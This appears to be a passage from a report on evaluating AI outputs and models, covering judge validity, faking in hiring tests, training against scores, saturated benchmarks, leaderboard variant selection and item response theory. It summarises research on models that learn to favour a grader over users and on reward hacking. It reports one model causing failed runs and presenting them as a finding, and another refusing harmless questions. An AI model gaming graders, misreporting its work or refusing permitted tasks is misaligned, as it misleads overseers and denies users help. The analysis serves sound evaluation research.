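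Gui and colleagues compared their cap with a softer rule that uses all 32 answers and favours higher-ranked ones by an amount chosen from labelled data. In the six failures, each rule improved accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. Across all 65 combinations, the cap gained 0.9 points and the softer rule gained 0.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

A cap is a sensible default because it is easy to explain and check, and it reduces the number of answers the developer has to generate. A softer rule justifies generating more answers when the curve shows that the top tenth is good overall but the highest few ranks are not. If the whole top tenth is no better than the pool, no way of choosing within it will help, and the developer needs a different judge.

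## Allowing for candidates that adapt to the test

The calculations so far assume a fixed pool, in which the evaluator chooses among candidates but doesn't change them. This assumption holds when a developer samples answers from a model that never learns from the scores, but not when candidates adapt to the test. Job applicants adapt when they give the answers an employer wants, and language models adapt when developers train them on a judge's scores.

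### Applicants who improve their answers

Personality tests often ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I don't like to waste time." Applicants can easily guess the best answer, and employers can rarely check whether it is true. In *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) tested 197 applicants for jobs such as housekeeper and front desk clerk at a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort. They also tested 73 employees in the same jobs, who knew that managers would not see their answers.

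Both groups also completed a scale that aims to detect deliberate exaggeration. Applicants scored 1.09 standard deviations higher on it than employees did. About 13% of applicants had extreme scores, at least three standard deviations above the employees' average. Rosse and colleagues then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness and counted the extreme scorers among those a firm would hire from the top of the list:

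| Share hired | People hired | Extreme scorers among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 162 | 21 (13%) |
| Top 50% | 81 | 19 (23%) |
| Top 20% | 32 | 14 (44%) |
| Top 10% | 16 | 9 (56%) |
| Top 5% | 8 | 7 (88%) |

The last row covers only eight people, and the study did not measure how well anyone later performed. The exaggeration scale may also reflect real differences in character. Its correlation with the six components of conscientiousness averaged .43 among applicants and still .23 among employees, who had little reason to exaggerate. *An Investigation of Faking* (Boyce, 2005) describes a study in which such scales behaved much the same for applicants as for students who answered anonymously. Some of the seven extreme scorers may therefore have been as conscientious as they claimed.

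An experiment that Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton published in 2003 did measure performance. Participants took a test of achievement motivation, some with an incentive to score well and some without, and then performed a task. Among high scorers, the test predicted performance less accurately in the incentive group. When the researchers simulated selecting only a small share of all participants, people from the incentive group were more likely to be chosen, and they performed worse on average than those chosen from the other group.

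### Why overall validity can hide the problem

Many psychologists have nonetheless concluded that faking matters little. Ellingson, Sackett and Connelly (2007), in *Personality assessment across selection and development contexts*, compared the scores of people who took the same test once for selection and once for their own development, and found an average difference of only about .075 standard deviations. Boyce retested applicants after a company hired them and found that faking had changed their rank order, but did not establish that it had reduced the test's validity.

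In *The impact of correlations for faking on the validity of noncognitive measures*, Schmitt and Oswald (2006) simulated 2,304 hiring situations. Removing suspected fakers barely changed the average performance of the people hired, which depended mostly on the test's validity and the selection ratio. But their strictest selection ratio was 10%, and they described faking only by its correlations with test scores and performance. A simulation like this can miss a small group of heavy fakers concentrated in the top ranks.

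Mueller-Hanson (2002) reconciles the two sets of findings in *Impression Management Strategy and Faking Behavior in the Self-Report Measurement of Personality* by suggesting that applicants as a whole may fake very little, while a few fake heavily and are likely to be over-represented among the high scorers. Rosse and colleagues add that a correlation across all applicants is insensitive to changes in rank among those at the top.

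The judge with a validity of .50 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 5% of answers gain a feature that raises their scores by two standard deviations and has no connection with quality. The average score rises by only .10 standard deviations, close to the difference that Ellingson and colleagues found, and validity in the whole pool falls from .50 to .46. Selection then changes as follows:

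| Share kept | Inflated answers among them | Correlation, before and after | Gain, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 90% | 6% | .44, .39 | 0.10, 0.10 |
| Top 50% | 10% | .33, .23 | 0.40, 0.38 |
| Top 10% | 35% | .23, .07 | 0.88, 0.72 |
| Top 1% | 85% | .18, .16 | 1.33, 0.87 |

A developer loses almost none of the gain by keeping the top half of answers, but about a third of it by keeping the top 1%. The correlation falls most in the top 10%, where answers with inflated scores are mixed with better answers that got similar scores without inflation. In the top 1%, nearly every score is inflated, so inflation has less effect on the order of the answers.

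Newer evidence suggests that faking also lowers overall validity by more than this example implies. *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion-Related Validity of Personality Assessments* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2025) combined 80 pairs of samples, each with one group that answered honestly and one that had a motive to fake. Across five personality traits, validity averaged .05 to .08 lower in the motivated groups, leaving 64% to 72% of the honest groups' validity. Validity fell both among real applicants and among people researchers told to fake, but the tests generally remained useful.

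*Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low-Stakes and High-Stakes Employment Settings* (Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, 2025) found a larger loss in matched studies, where validity was .27 when little depended on the result and .12 when a job did. In unmatched studies, validity was .17 and .13 respectively. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but both meta-analyses contradict the view that faking leaves validity unchanged.

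*Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) cites studies in which faking reduced a test's correlation with the criterion, had no effect on it, or increased it. One possible reason for an increase is that the skills people use to present themselves well also help in some jobs, such as sales. Tett and Simonet object that a conscientiousness test that predicts sales through self-promotion no longer measures conscientiousness, and an employer cannot use it to find careful workers.

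In an online experiment with 652 participants, Huber, Kuncel and colleagues (2021) found signs that faking raised ordinary rating scales' correlations with the criteria while making the scales worse measures of the intended traits. Several of the criteria in their paper, *Faking and the Validity of Personality Tests*, were participants' own reports of their work and grades, which they could exaggerate in the same way. Similarly, if an AI evaluator and its criterion both overrate confident answers, their agreement can become a poor guide to quality when a model learns to sound confident.

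### Training a model against the score

An applicant prepares for a test a few times, whereas a model in training may receive scores on millions of answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of raising a score: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs (best-of-n), and rewriting its prompt. All three can exploit the same mistake in an evaluator. If a judge overrates long answers, training can make answers longer, best-of-n can pick the longest, and rewriting the prompt can add a request for more detail.

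In one case Wahi describes, an automated change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that passed a judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change.

Wahi treats selection from a fixed pool of candidates separately from two kinds of adaptation. In the simpler kind, developers repeatedly revise a model or prompt against an unchanged evaluator. In co-adaptation, they also repair the evaluator when they find a fault, and the model then adapts to the repaired version. A validity figure for the old evaluator does not apply to the repaired one, whose own figure starts to go out of date once training resumes.

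A cap on n keeps rare faults rare under best-of-n, but training has no such limit, because each round starts from the pool that the last one produced. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a feature that adds two standard deviations to the judge's score and lowers quality by half a standard deviation. Each round of training doubles the odds that an answer has the feature. This is roughly what happens, while the feature is rare, if developers train the model to reproduce the higher-scoring half of its answers. Leaving out any real improvement from training, the pool changes like this:

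| Rounds of training | Answers with the feature | Validity in the current pool | Change in average score | Change in average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | .50 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3% | .44 | +0.06 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 51% | .17 | +1.01 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 97% | .44 | +1.94 | −0.48 |

An audit of 1,200 answers before training would probably include only one or two with the feature. The developer would therefore measure a validity of about .50 and have no reason to expect trouble, even though that figure is badly out of date by round 10.

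By round 15, validity has nearly recovered, but only because almost every answer now has the fault, so the fault hardly affects how the answers rank. A new audit that measured only the correlation would look reassuring, even though average quality had fallen by nearly half a standard deviation. Developers therefore need to compare quality between versions of the model as well as between answers from the latest version.

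### How quickly a validity figure expires

How fast an error spreads depends on the model and the training method. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models. These methods raise the probability of answers that score above the model's current average, but each answer's effect on its own probability is proportional to how often the model already produces it.

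An overrated answer that the model almost never gives may therefore have little effect. Shang and colleagues prove that training with such errors stays close to training with a perfect evaluator if the affected answers are rare enough at the start. The highest starting frequency the proof allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. The proof covers a simplified model with a single prompt. In a real language model, answers to many prompts can share a feature, such as an overconfident tone, that may be common even if each answer is rare.

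Some evaluator errors even help training. Suppose a model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one. With a perfect evaluator, training may first make the mediocre answer more common and then stall for a long time. An evaluator that wrongly scores the mediocre answer low can steer the model away from it, so the excellent answer becomes common sooner.

This weakens the link between an audit and the outcome of training. Pairwise accuracy counts every ranking mistake equally, although some mistakes do much more harm than others. Shang and colleagues designed versions of the measure that weight mistakes by their likely harm to training. These usually predicted a model's later performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation could still be weak. An audit before training can rule out a useless judge but can't show how good the trained model will be.

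The model may also learn about the evaluator itself. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

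The contrast matters because ordinary tests rarely separate the two explanations. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims to please the grader looks the same as one that aims to help users. The experiment covers one training run, so it doesn't show how common the change is in released models, but it suggests that more training against a grader can strengthen a general tendency to give graders what they reward, as well as any specific habit that one judge overrates. A model with this tendency might adapt quickly to a replacement judge if it can work out what that judge rewards.

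### Measuring again after each round

Loy and colleagues advise employers to treat validity figures from low-stakes settings as provisional until they have results from real applicants. A developer can treat a validity figure from before training the same way. The figure applies to one evaluator and one version of a model, so the developer should record both with it and measure validity again after each round of training. If training consists of thousands of small updates, the developer can measure validity at regular checkpoints, and sooner if the average score jumps.

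Each new audit should collect fresh answers from the latest version and mix them in random order with the previous version's answers to the same prompts, so that raters do not know which version wrote which answer. The developer can then compare quality between versions even if the raters have become stricter or more lenient. With four answers per version to each of 300 prompts, the margin of error for a change in average quality is about ±0.08 within-prompt standard deviations, if the change is similar across prompts.

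Under the gain formula, a one-point rise in standardized scores should bring half a point of quality when validity is .50. A much smaller gain in quality suggests that the model is learning what the judge overrates. In the training example, scores had risen by 1.01 after ten rounds while quality had fallen by 0.25. A comparison of this size would easily detect that fall, but it would miss the drop of 0.02 after five rounds. The developer should also read some of the answers whose scores rose most, since a new habit may be obvious to a person before it changes the averages.

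If the score keeps rising while the criterion stays flat or falls, the developer should stop training against that score. Returning to an earlier version of the model is safer than repairing the judge and continuing from the latest one, because the latest version still has the habits it learned. After a repair, the developer needs to measure validity again on answers from the version that will resume training.

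### Keeping a criterion out of training

These comparisons work only if the model has not adapted to the criterion too. The developer should keep the raters' labels out of the training data and should not use them to choose among training settings, prompts or saved versions of the model, because every such choice selects on the criterion. One choice does little harm. If 20 equally good versions each had 1,200 labels, the highest-scoring one would look only about 0.05 standard deviations better than it was. But over dozens of rounds, the developer may come to favour whatever the criterion overrates.

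One solution is to divide the labels into two sets. The developer uses the first for routine decisions and the second only for occasional checks, such as before a release. Once results from the second set have influenced a decision, the developer should replace its prompts with new ones.

The criterion should also make different mistakes from the evaluator, and a second language model may make the same ones. Expert judgments, software tests that the evaluated model has never trained on, and records of whether users completed their tasks are better choices where available. They have faults too, but a habit that earns undeserved credit from the evaluator is less likely to earn it on all of these measures.

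### Screening out the worst

Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton distinguish "selecting in", which uses a test to pick the best candidates, from "selecting out", which uses it only to reject the worst. Selecting out is less vulnerable to inflated scores because it doesn't depend on how the top candidates are ranked. In the earlier example with 5% inflated answers, rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth gained 0.10 standard deviations with or without the inflation.

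That gain is small, but a screen can remove many more bad answers than good ones. With a validity of .50 and normally distributed scores, rejecting the lowest-scoring tenth removes about 32% of the worst tenth of answers and less than 1% of the best tenth. The developer can then choose among the remaining answers another way, such as by expert review, or return one at random if further selection isn't worth the effort.

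The order of the steps matters in hiring too. *Modelling the Effect of Combining Fakable and Non-Fakable Measures on Selectee Performance* simulated employers who combined a conscientiousness test, which applicants can fake, with a cognitive ability test, which they can't. How faking affected the performance of those hired depended largely on whether the employer averaged the two scores or used one test to screen applicants first. For AI outputs, a sensible arrangement is to let the judge reject obvious failures first and leave the final choice to an evaluator that the model has not trained against.

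A similar limit can help during training. The developer can give every answer above a certain score the same reward, so that training doesn't push the score any higher. But this also removes the reward for improving an answer that already passes, so the model may keep producing mediocre ones.

Screening out is also vulnerable to adaptation, because the worst candidates often have the most to gain from it. Tett and Simonet note that people low on a desirable trait have the most room to exaggerate it. If a model learns to make poor answers look adequate, a lenient screen won't stop them from passing. The developer should therefore avoid training the model on the score that the screen uses, and should regularly have people rate a random sample of both accepted and rejected answers. If the accepted answers are no longer clearly better than the rejected ones, the screen has stopped working.

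## Comparing models whose scores are bunched near the top

A developer choosing a language model selects among whole models, usually by benchmark score. The leading models now score close to the maximum on many benchmarks. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's scores as 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model explores unfamiliar environments. OpenAI describes the ARC-AGI-3 score as the limit of what the test can measure.

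### Why a good benchmark may not order the leaders

A benchmark that ranks a wide range of models almost perfectly can still rank the best few poorly. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) describes the same problem in scientific peer review and calls it signal shrinkage. As a field matures, the true differences between papers get smaller, but reviewers' errors don't. If reviewers verify nothing directly, the correlation between score and true value follows the earlier formula for independent errors, 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε is the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of the true values.

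On a benchmark with 500 questions, true accuracy might have a standard deviation of 20 points across all models, while luck in the choice of questions adds an error of about 2 points. The correlation between score and true accuracy is then .995. Among the leading models, true accuracy might have a standard deviation of only half a point, with an error of about 1 point, and the correlation falls to .45. If there are ten such models, the true accuracy of the top scorer is on average only 0.3 points above the group's mean, while that of the most accurate model is on average 0.8 points above it.

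Standard errors get smaller near the top of the scale, but differences between models shrink faster. Doubling a model's odds of answering correctly raises its score from 50% to 67% in the middle of the scale, but from 95% to 97.4% near the top. With 500 questions for each model, the first improvement is 5.4 times its standard error, and the second is twice its standard error.

### Two models at 94% and 95%

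Suppose one model answers 470 of 500 questions correctly (94%) and another 475 (95%). The standard error of a score p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 1.06 percentage points for the first model and 0.97 for the second. If each model had its own random sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.06² + 0.97²), or 1.44 points. The 95% interval for the second model's lead would run from −1.8 to 3.8 points.

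Models usually answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. Perhaps both fail the same 15 questions, the first model alone fails another 15, and the second alone fails another 10. Only the 25 questions that one model fails and the other passes distinguish them. The standard error of the difference falls to 1.0 point, and the interval becomes −1 to 3. If the models were equally good, the 25 questions would split at least as unevenly as 15 to 10 about 42% of the time.

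With this much overlap in errors, the developer would need about 4,000 shared questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference. If the models answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 8,000.

Many tests are far smaller. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) compared 17 models on 21 programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with 63 runs per model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 runs, and Claude Fable 5 in 57. A difference of one run is far too small to rank them, especially since repeated runs of a task tend to succeed or fail together. Their costs differed more clearly, at $75, $120 and $146 for the full set. A developer who treats the three as tied on accuracy can reasonably choose the cheapest.

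### Flawed questions at the top of the scale

Adding questions reduces sampling error but doesn't help if many of the questions are faulty. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real problems in open-source software and checks each fix with tests the model can't see. Over the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

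OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 problems:

- In 49, the tests required details that the problem didn't call for. One set of tests would run only if the fix included a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned.
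- In 26, the tests also checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault, while its tests covered three.
- The other seven had various faults.

If no model could solve any of the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models would already have been close to it. Yet according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Anthropic reported a score of 95.5% for Claude Fable 5 that June. Even if the model solved every other problem, it must also have passed at least about 59 of the 82.

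Fable 5 may have scored high because it remembered the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description omitted, along with the software version that introduced it. A strong model might also guess such details from a project's conventions, so the high score does not prove that Fable 5 remembered the answers. Either way, passing these problems is weak evidence of better engineering.

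A faulty problem is worse for ranking when only some models can get around the fault, because a problem that every model fails lowers all their scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. A model that remembers the solutions to five such problems out of 500 gains one percentage point, which is as much as the gap between the two models at 94% and 95%.

The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so it was much better at finding tests that reject correct fixes than tests that accept wrong ones. The true error rate could therefore be higher. Other benchmarks have problems too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in its latest reviews the research group Epoch AI approved one benchmark, graded three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four others.

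### Requiring the right answer every time

One way to separate the top models is to measure how consistently they succeed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers used the results to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of a family's four questions four times.

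| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% ± 1.5 | 92.4% ± 4.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% ± 1.5 | 86.9% ± 5.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% ± 1.5 | 85.8% ± 5.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% ± 1.6 | 83.4% ± 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% ± 1.7 | 80.5% ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% ± 2.6 | 63.0% ± 7.6 |

The top five models are within 2.2 points on a single try but 11.9 points apart on consistency. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranked twelfth, trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and 29.4 on consistency. Its refusals to answer harmless questions account for 4.4 points of the consistency gap.

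The stricter measure helps less than the wider gaps suggest, because the margins of error also grow. If the two models' errors are independent, the margin for the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Opus 5.5 rises from about 3.0 to 8.7 points. The gap becomes 4.5 times as large, but only about 1.5 times as large relative to its margin. That improvement is still useful, because matching it with single tries would take more than twice as many questions.

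The two measures also rank the 18 models almost identically, with only two neighbouring pairs changing places. Consistency therefore seems to spread out the top scores without changing which models lead. Consistency is the more relevant figure for a developer who wants to automate a task without checking every result.

### A near tie on an index and a 17-point gap at work

Combining benchmarks reduces the influence of any one test's faults. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, which were graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2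 Astra averaged 65%.

This result shows that two models with similar index scores can do quite different work, but it can't show how well the index predicts work quality in general. Any two points lie exactly on a straight line, so a correlation based on two models is always 1 or −1, or undefined if they tie on either measure. By contrast, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that an earlier pair, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, and those two were also close on the index.

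Including all six models would not help much. With six, a correlation has to exceed .81 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. Even if the index correlated .90 with work quality across all models, the formula for direct range restriction gives a correlation of only .65 among the top tenth. A test of six leading models would therefore often find no clear relationship between the index and work quality, even if the index were very good.

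The size of the gap is uncertain too. The October round had only 11 tasks. If November's had about as many, and the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error would be about ±17 points, as large as the gap itself. Hong and colleagues also warn that a model may earn its score on the easier items in the grading scheme. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. An employer might care more about that one mistake than about several items the model got right.

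The models may also have different strengths, which an index averages. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks but judge it poor at software engineering. Fable 5.2 was well ahead on Epoch's tasks but only ninth for consistency in Kelly and colleagues' test.

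Such strengths hardly affect the ranking of models that differ greatly in general ability, but they can decide the order of the leaders, so a developer with a particular use in mind should test the top few models on that use. Small differences on the index are a weak reason to choose between them. Mantell and Stewart report that Fable 5.1's index score was 166 by late October, so it had changed by as much as the earlier gap between the two models.

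### When a developer publishes only its best variant

A leaderboard score is even harder to interpret if the developer tested several versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose k versions are equally good, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard error σ. The published score is then too high, on average, by the expected value of the largest of the k errors.

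For two variants, the calculation is short:

1. The higher score equals the average of the two scores plus half the gap between them.
2. The average of the two scores is right on average, so the inflation is half the average gap.
3. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. The average size of a normally distributed difference is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so the average gap is 2σ/√π.
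4. Half of that is σ/√π, or 0.56σ.

For more variants, the inflation is σ times the average highest value of k draws from a standard normal distribution, the same figure that gives the winner's average score in best-of-n. The third column of the table uses a standard error of 1 point, which is about right for a score of 95% on 500 questions. The last column uses a standard error of 11 points on Chatbot Arena's rating scale.

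| Variants tested | Inflation in standard errors | Benchmark with 500 questions | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.6 | 6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.5 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 22 |

If all the variants answer the same questions, some of the luck in their scores is shared, and picking the highest scorer doesn't select for that part. If their errors overlapped as much as those of the models at 94% and 95%, the inflation on the benchmark would be about 30% smaller. On Chatbot Arena, different people judge each variant on different prompts, so the errors in the variants' scores are closer to independent.

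The last row reflects a real case. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The leaderboard let some companies test many models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose.

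Researchers submitted the same model to the live leaderboard twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce.

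When variants differ in strength, choosing the best score also tends to find a better model, so only part of the winner's lead is inflation. If the true strengths of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 10 Arena points, the winner would score about 30 points above their average, and about 13 of those points would be real. Singh and colleagues' simulations combine the real gain with the inflation. The total is about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 for only 10 in another, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the inflation.

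The leaderboard's organizers disputed the study, replying that they invite every company to submit models and that one company isn't treated unfairly because another chooses to submit more. This addresses access, but scores can be inflated even when access is equal. If every company tested 27 equally capable variants, the ranking might be fair, but every published score would still be about 22 points too high. The ranking is also distorted when some companies test 27 variants and others test one.

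### Correcting the winner's score

The most reliable remedy is to test the winner again on new questions, or to count only votes cast after the developer has chosen it. The errors that helped it win do not carry over, so the new score is right on average. Running the same questions again removes only the randomness in the model's answers, since a variant that those questions happened to favor will be favored again. The developer should publish the new score instead of averaging it with the old one, and should use the same new questions to retest any rival it compares with the winner.

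If a retest is too expensive, the developer can shrink the winner's score towards the average of all the variants, which corrects for regression to the mean. In an invented example, ten variants each answer a different sample of 500 questions:

1. Their scores average 94.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the highest is 96.0%.
2. At 94%, the standard error is 1.06 points, so luck accounts for a variance of about 1.12 out of the observed 1.69.
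3. The remaining 0.57 is the estimated variance in true accuracy, about a third of the total.
4. The winner keeps a third of its two-point lead, which gives an estimate of 94.7%.

If the scores vary less than they would by chance alone, the best estimate is that the variants are equally good, and the developer can choose between them on cost or speed. With only a few variants, the estimate of the true variance is very uncertain, so retesting them is better than relying on it.

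Readers can't make either correction unless they know how many variants the developer tested. Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a disclosed number of private variants, such as three at a time. If the variants were equally good, choosing the best score from three instead of 27 would cut the inflation on Chatbot Arena from about 22 points to 9. But under a limit on simultaneous tests, a company could test three new variants a month and still choose from 36 after a year. The published count should therefore include every checkpoint, prompt and setting whose score could have influenced the choice, whenever the company tested it.

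## Designing an evaluation that still discriminates at the top

When a benchmark can no longer separate the leading models, adding harder questions can separate them with far fewer new questions than adding more of the same kind. Educational testing has a theory for choosing these harder questions.

### Putting the items where the decision falls

Item response theory describes the chance that a test-taker answers a particular question, or item, correctly. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply its two-parameter form to language models:

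chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly.

An item's information measures how much its result helps to estimate a model's ability. If P is the chance of a correct answer, the information is a² × P × (1 − P). It is highest when P is 50%, and close to zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail.

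Suppose two leading models have abilities of 2.75 and 3.25. A developer can test them with easy items (b = 0) or hard ones (b = 3), and all the items have a discrimination of 1:

| | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model's success rate | 94.0% | 43.8% |
| Stronger model's success rate | 96.3% | 56.2% |
| Information per item at an ability of 3 | .045 | .25 |
| Items needed to detect the difference | 1,400 | 250 |

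The last row gives the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the two models' errors are independent. The models differ by the same amount in both columns, but a hard item is about 5.5 times as informative as an easy one.

Higher discrimination makes good placement more important. If the discrimination a is 2 instead of 1, the hard item's information rises from .25 to 1, but the easy item's falls from .045 to .010. Guessing also reduces information. When a is 1, the hard item's information falls from .25 to .15 if it has four options and a model can guess correctly a quarter of the time. Open-ended questions are therefore preferable when the developer can grade them reliably.

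Information adds up across independent items (*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, 2026), and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Reaching a standard error of .25 for a model with an ability of 3 takes 64 of the hard items or about 350 of the easy ones.

An item also has to resemble the work the developer cares about, because a hard puzzle may efficiently separate two models on a skill the developer doesn't need. Sackett and colleagues observe that the most valid hiring methods tend to be specific to a job, such as structured interviews and tests of job knowledge, and that general measures of ability or personality usually do less well.

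### Adaptive tests of language models

A fixed test has to include items for models of every level, so most of its items are too easy or too hard for any one model. An adaptive test chooses items as it goes:

1. Start with a provisional estimate of the model's ability.
2. Give the model the unused item with the most information at that estimate.
3. Update the estimate from all the answers so far.
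4. Repeat until the standard error is small enough or the test reaches its maximum length.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) estimated item difficulties from the results of more than 3,000 models on a public leaderboard. Its adaptive test needed up to 90% fewer items than the full benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, 48 items chosen by the adaptive test estimated ability with an average error of .064, compared with .103 for 100 random items.

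Li and colleagues describe two models that each answered 83.3% of WinoGrande's questions correctly but received ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6. They explain that the first did better on the harder items. If every item discriminated equally well and no model guessed, models that answered the same number of the same items correctly would receive the same ability estimate, regardless of which items they got right. The gap therefore depends on each item's estimated discrimination and guessing rate, so those estimates need to be accurate.

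There is some evidence that ranking models by estimated ability gives more consistent results than ranking them by accuracy. When Li and colleagues randomly split WinoGrande's items in half, the models' rankings on the two halves correlated .98 by ability and .94 by accuracy. Rankings on two separate mathematics benchmarks correlated .74 by ability and .50 by accuracy. However, these correlations cover the whole range of models and could be much lower among the leaders.

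Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the benefit comes from the scoring or from the choice of items. They followed six models through training and used each model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another. Predictions based on accuracy on 100 random items were off by 16.9 places on average. Using ability estimates from random items reduced the error to 10.6 places, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 8.7. Most of the improvement in prediction therefore came from the scoring. Adaptive choice mainly reduced noise, cutting the fluctuation between successive versions of a model by about two-thirds.

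The main weakness of these methods is that they can't measure an item's difficulty when none of the models used for the estimate can solve it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that all such items receive the same maximum difficulty. A new model that beats every earlier one will quickly reach these items, and the test can no longer choose well among them. In one of Li and colleagues' checks, using models released before May 2024 to calibrate the items raised the error on later models from .084 to .126.

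There may also be too few strong models to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a recommended minimum of 200 test-takers for the two-parameter model. With 15 language models, the estimation did not converge. A simpler statistical model that gives every item the same discrimination needs less data, but it always ranks language models that took the same items by their number of correct answers. It can help to choose items, but it can't improve the ranking on a test that every language model has taken in full.

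A fixed set of well-chosen items is often enough. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied a data-analysis agent whose full test of 519 questions takes about three hours. They tried to reproduce the full score from fewer questions:

| Method | Average error with 100 questions | Average error with 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 2.94 points | 1.79 points |
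| Fixed set covering all difficulties | 2.65 points | 1.40 points |
| Adaptive, one ability | 2.92 points | 1.37 points |
| Adaptive, several abilities | 1.97 points | 1.03 points |

The adaptive test that allowed for several abilities was the most accurate, but the team deployed the fixed set because it was simpler to run. They wanted to recover the score on the whole benchmark, so it made sense to cover every level of difficulty. A developer who only wants to rank the best five models should use mostly items whose difficulty is close to those models' abilities.

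*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes building a fixed set of items by summing each item's information across models and keeping the items with the highest totals. If the sum includes many weak models, it will favour items that distinguish weak models from each other. To separate the leaders, the developer should sum over the leaders only.

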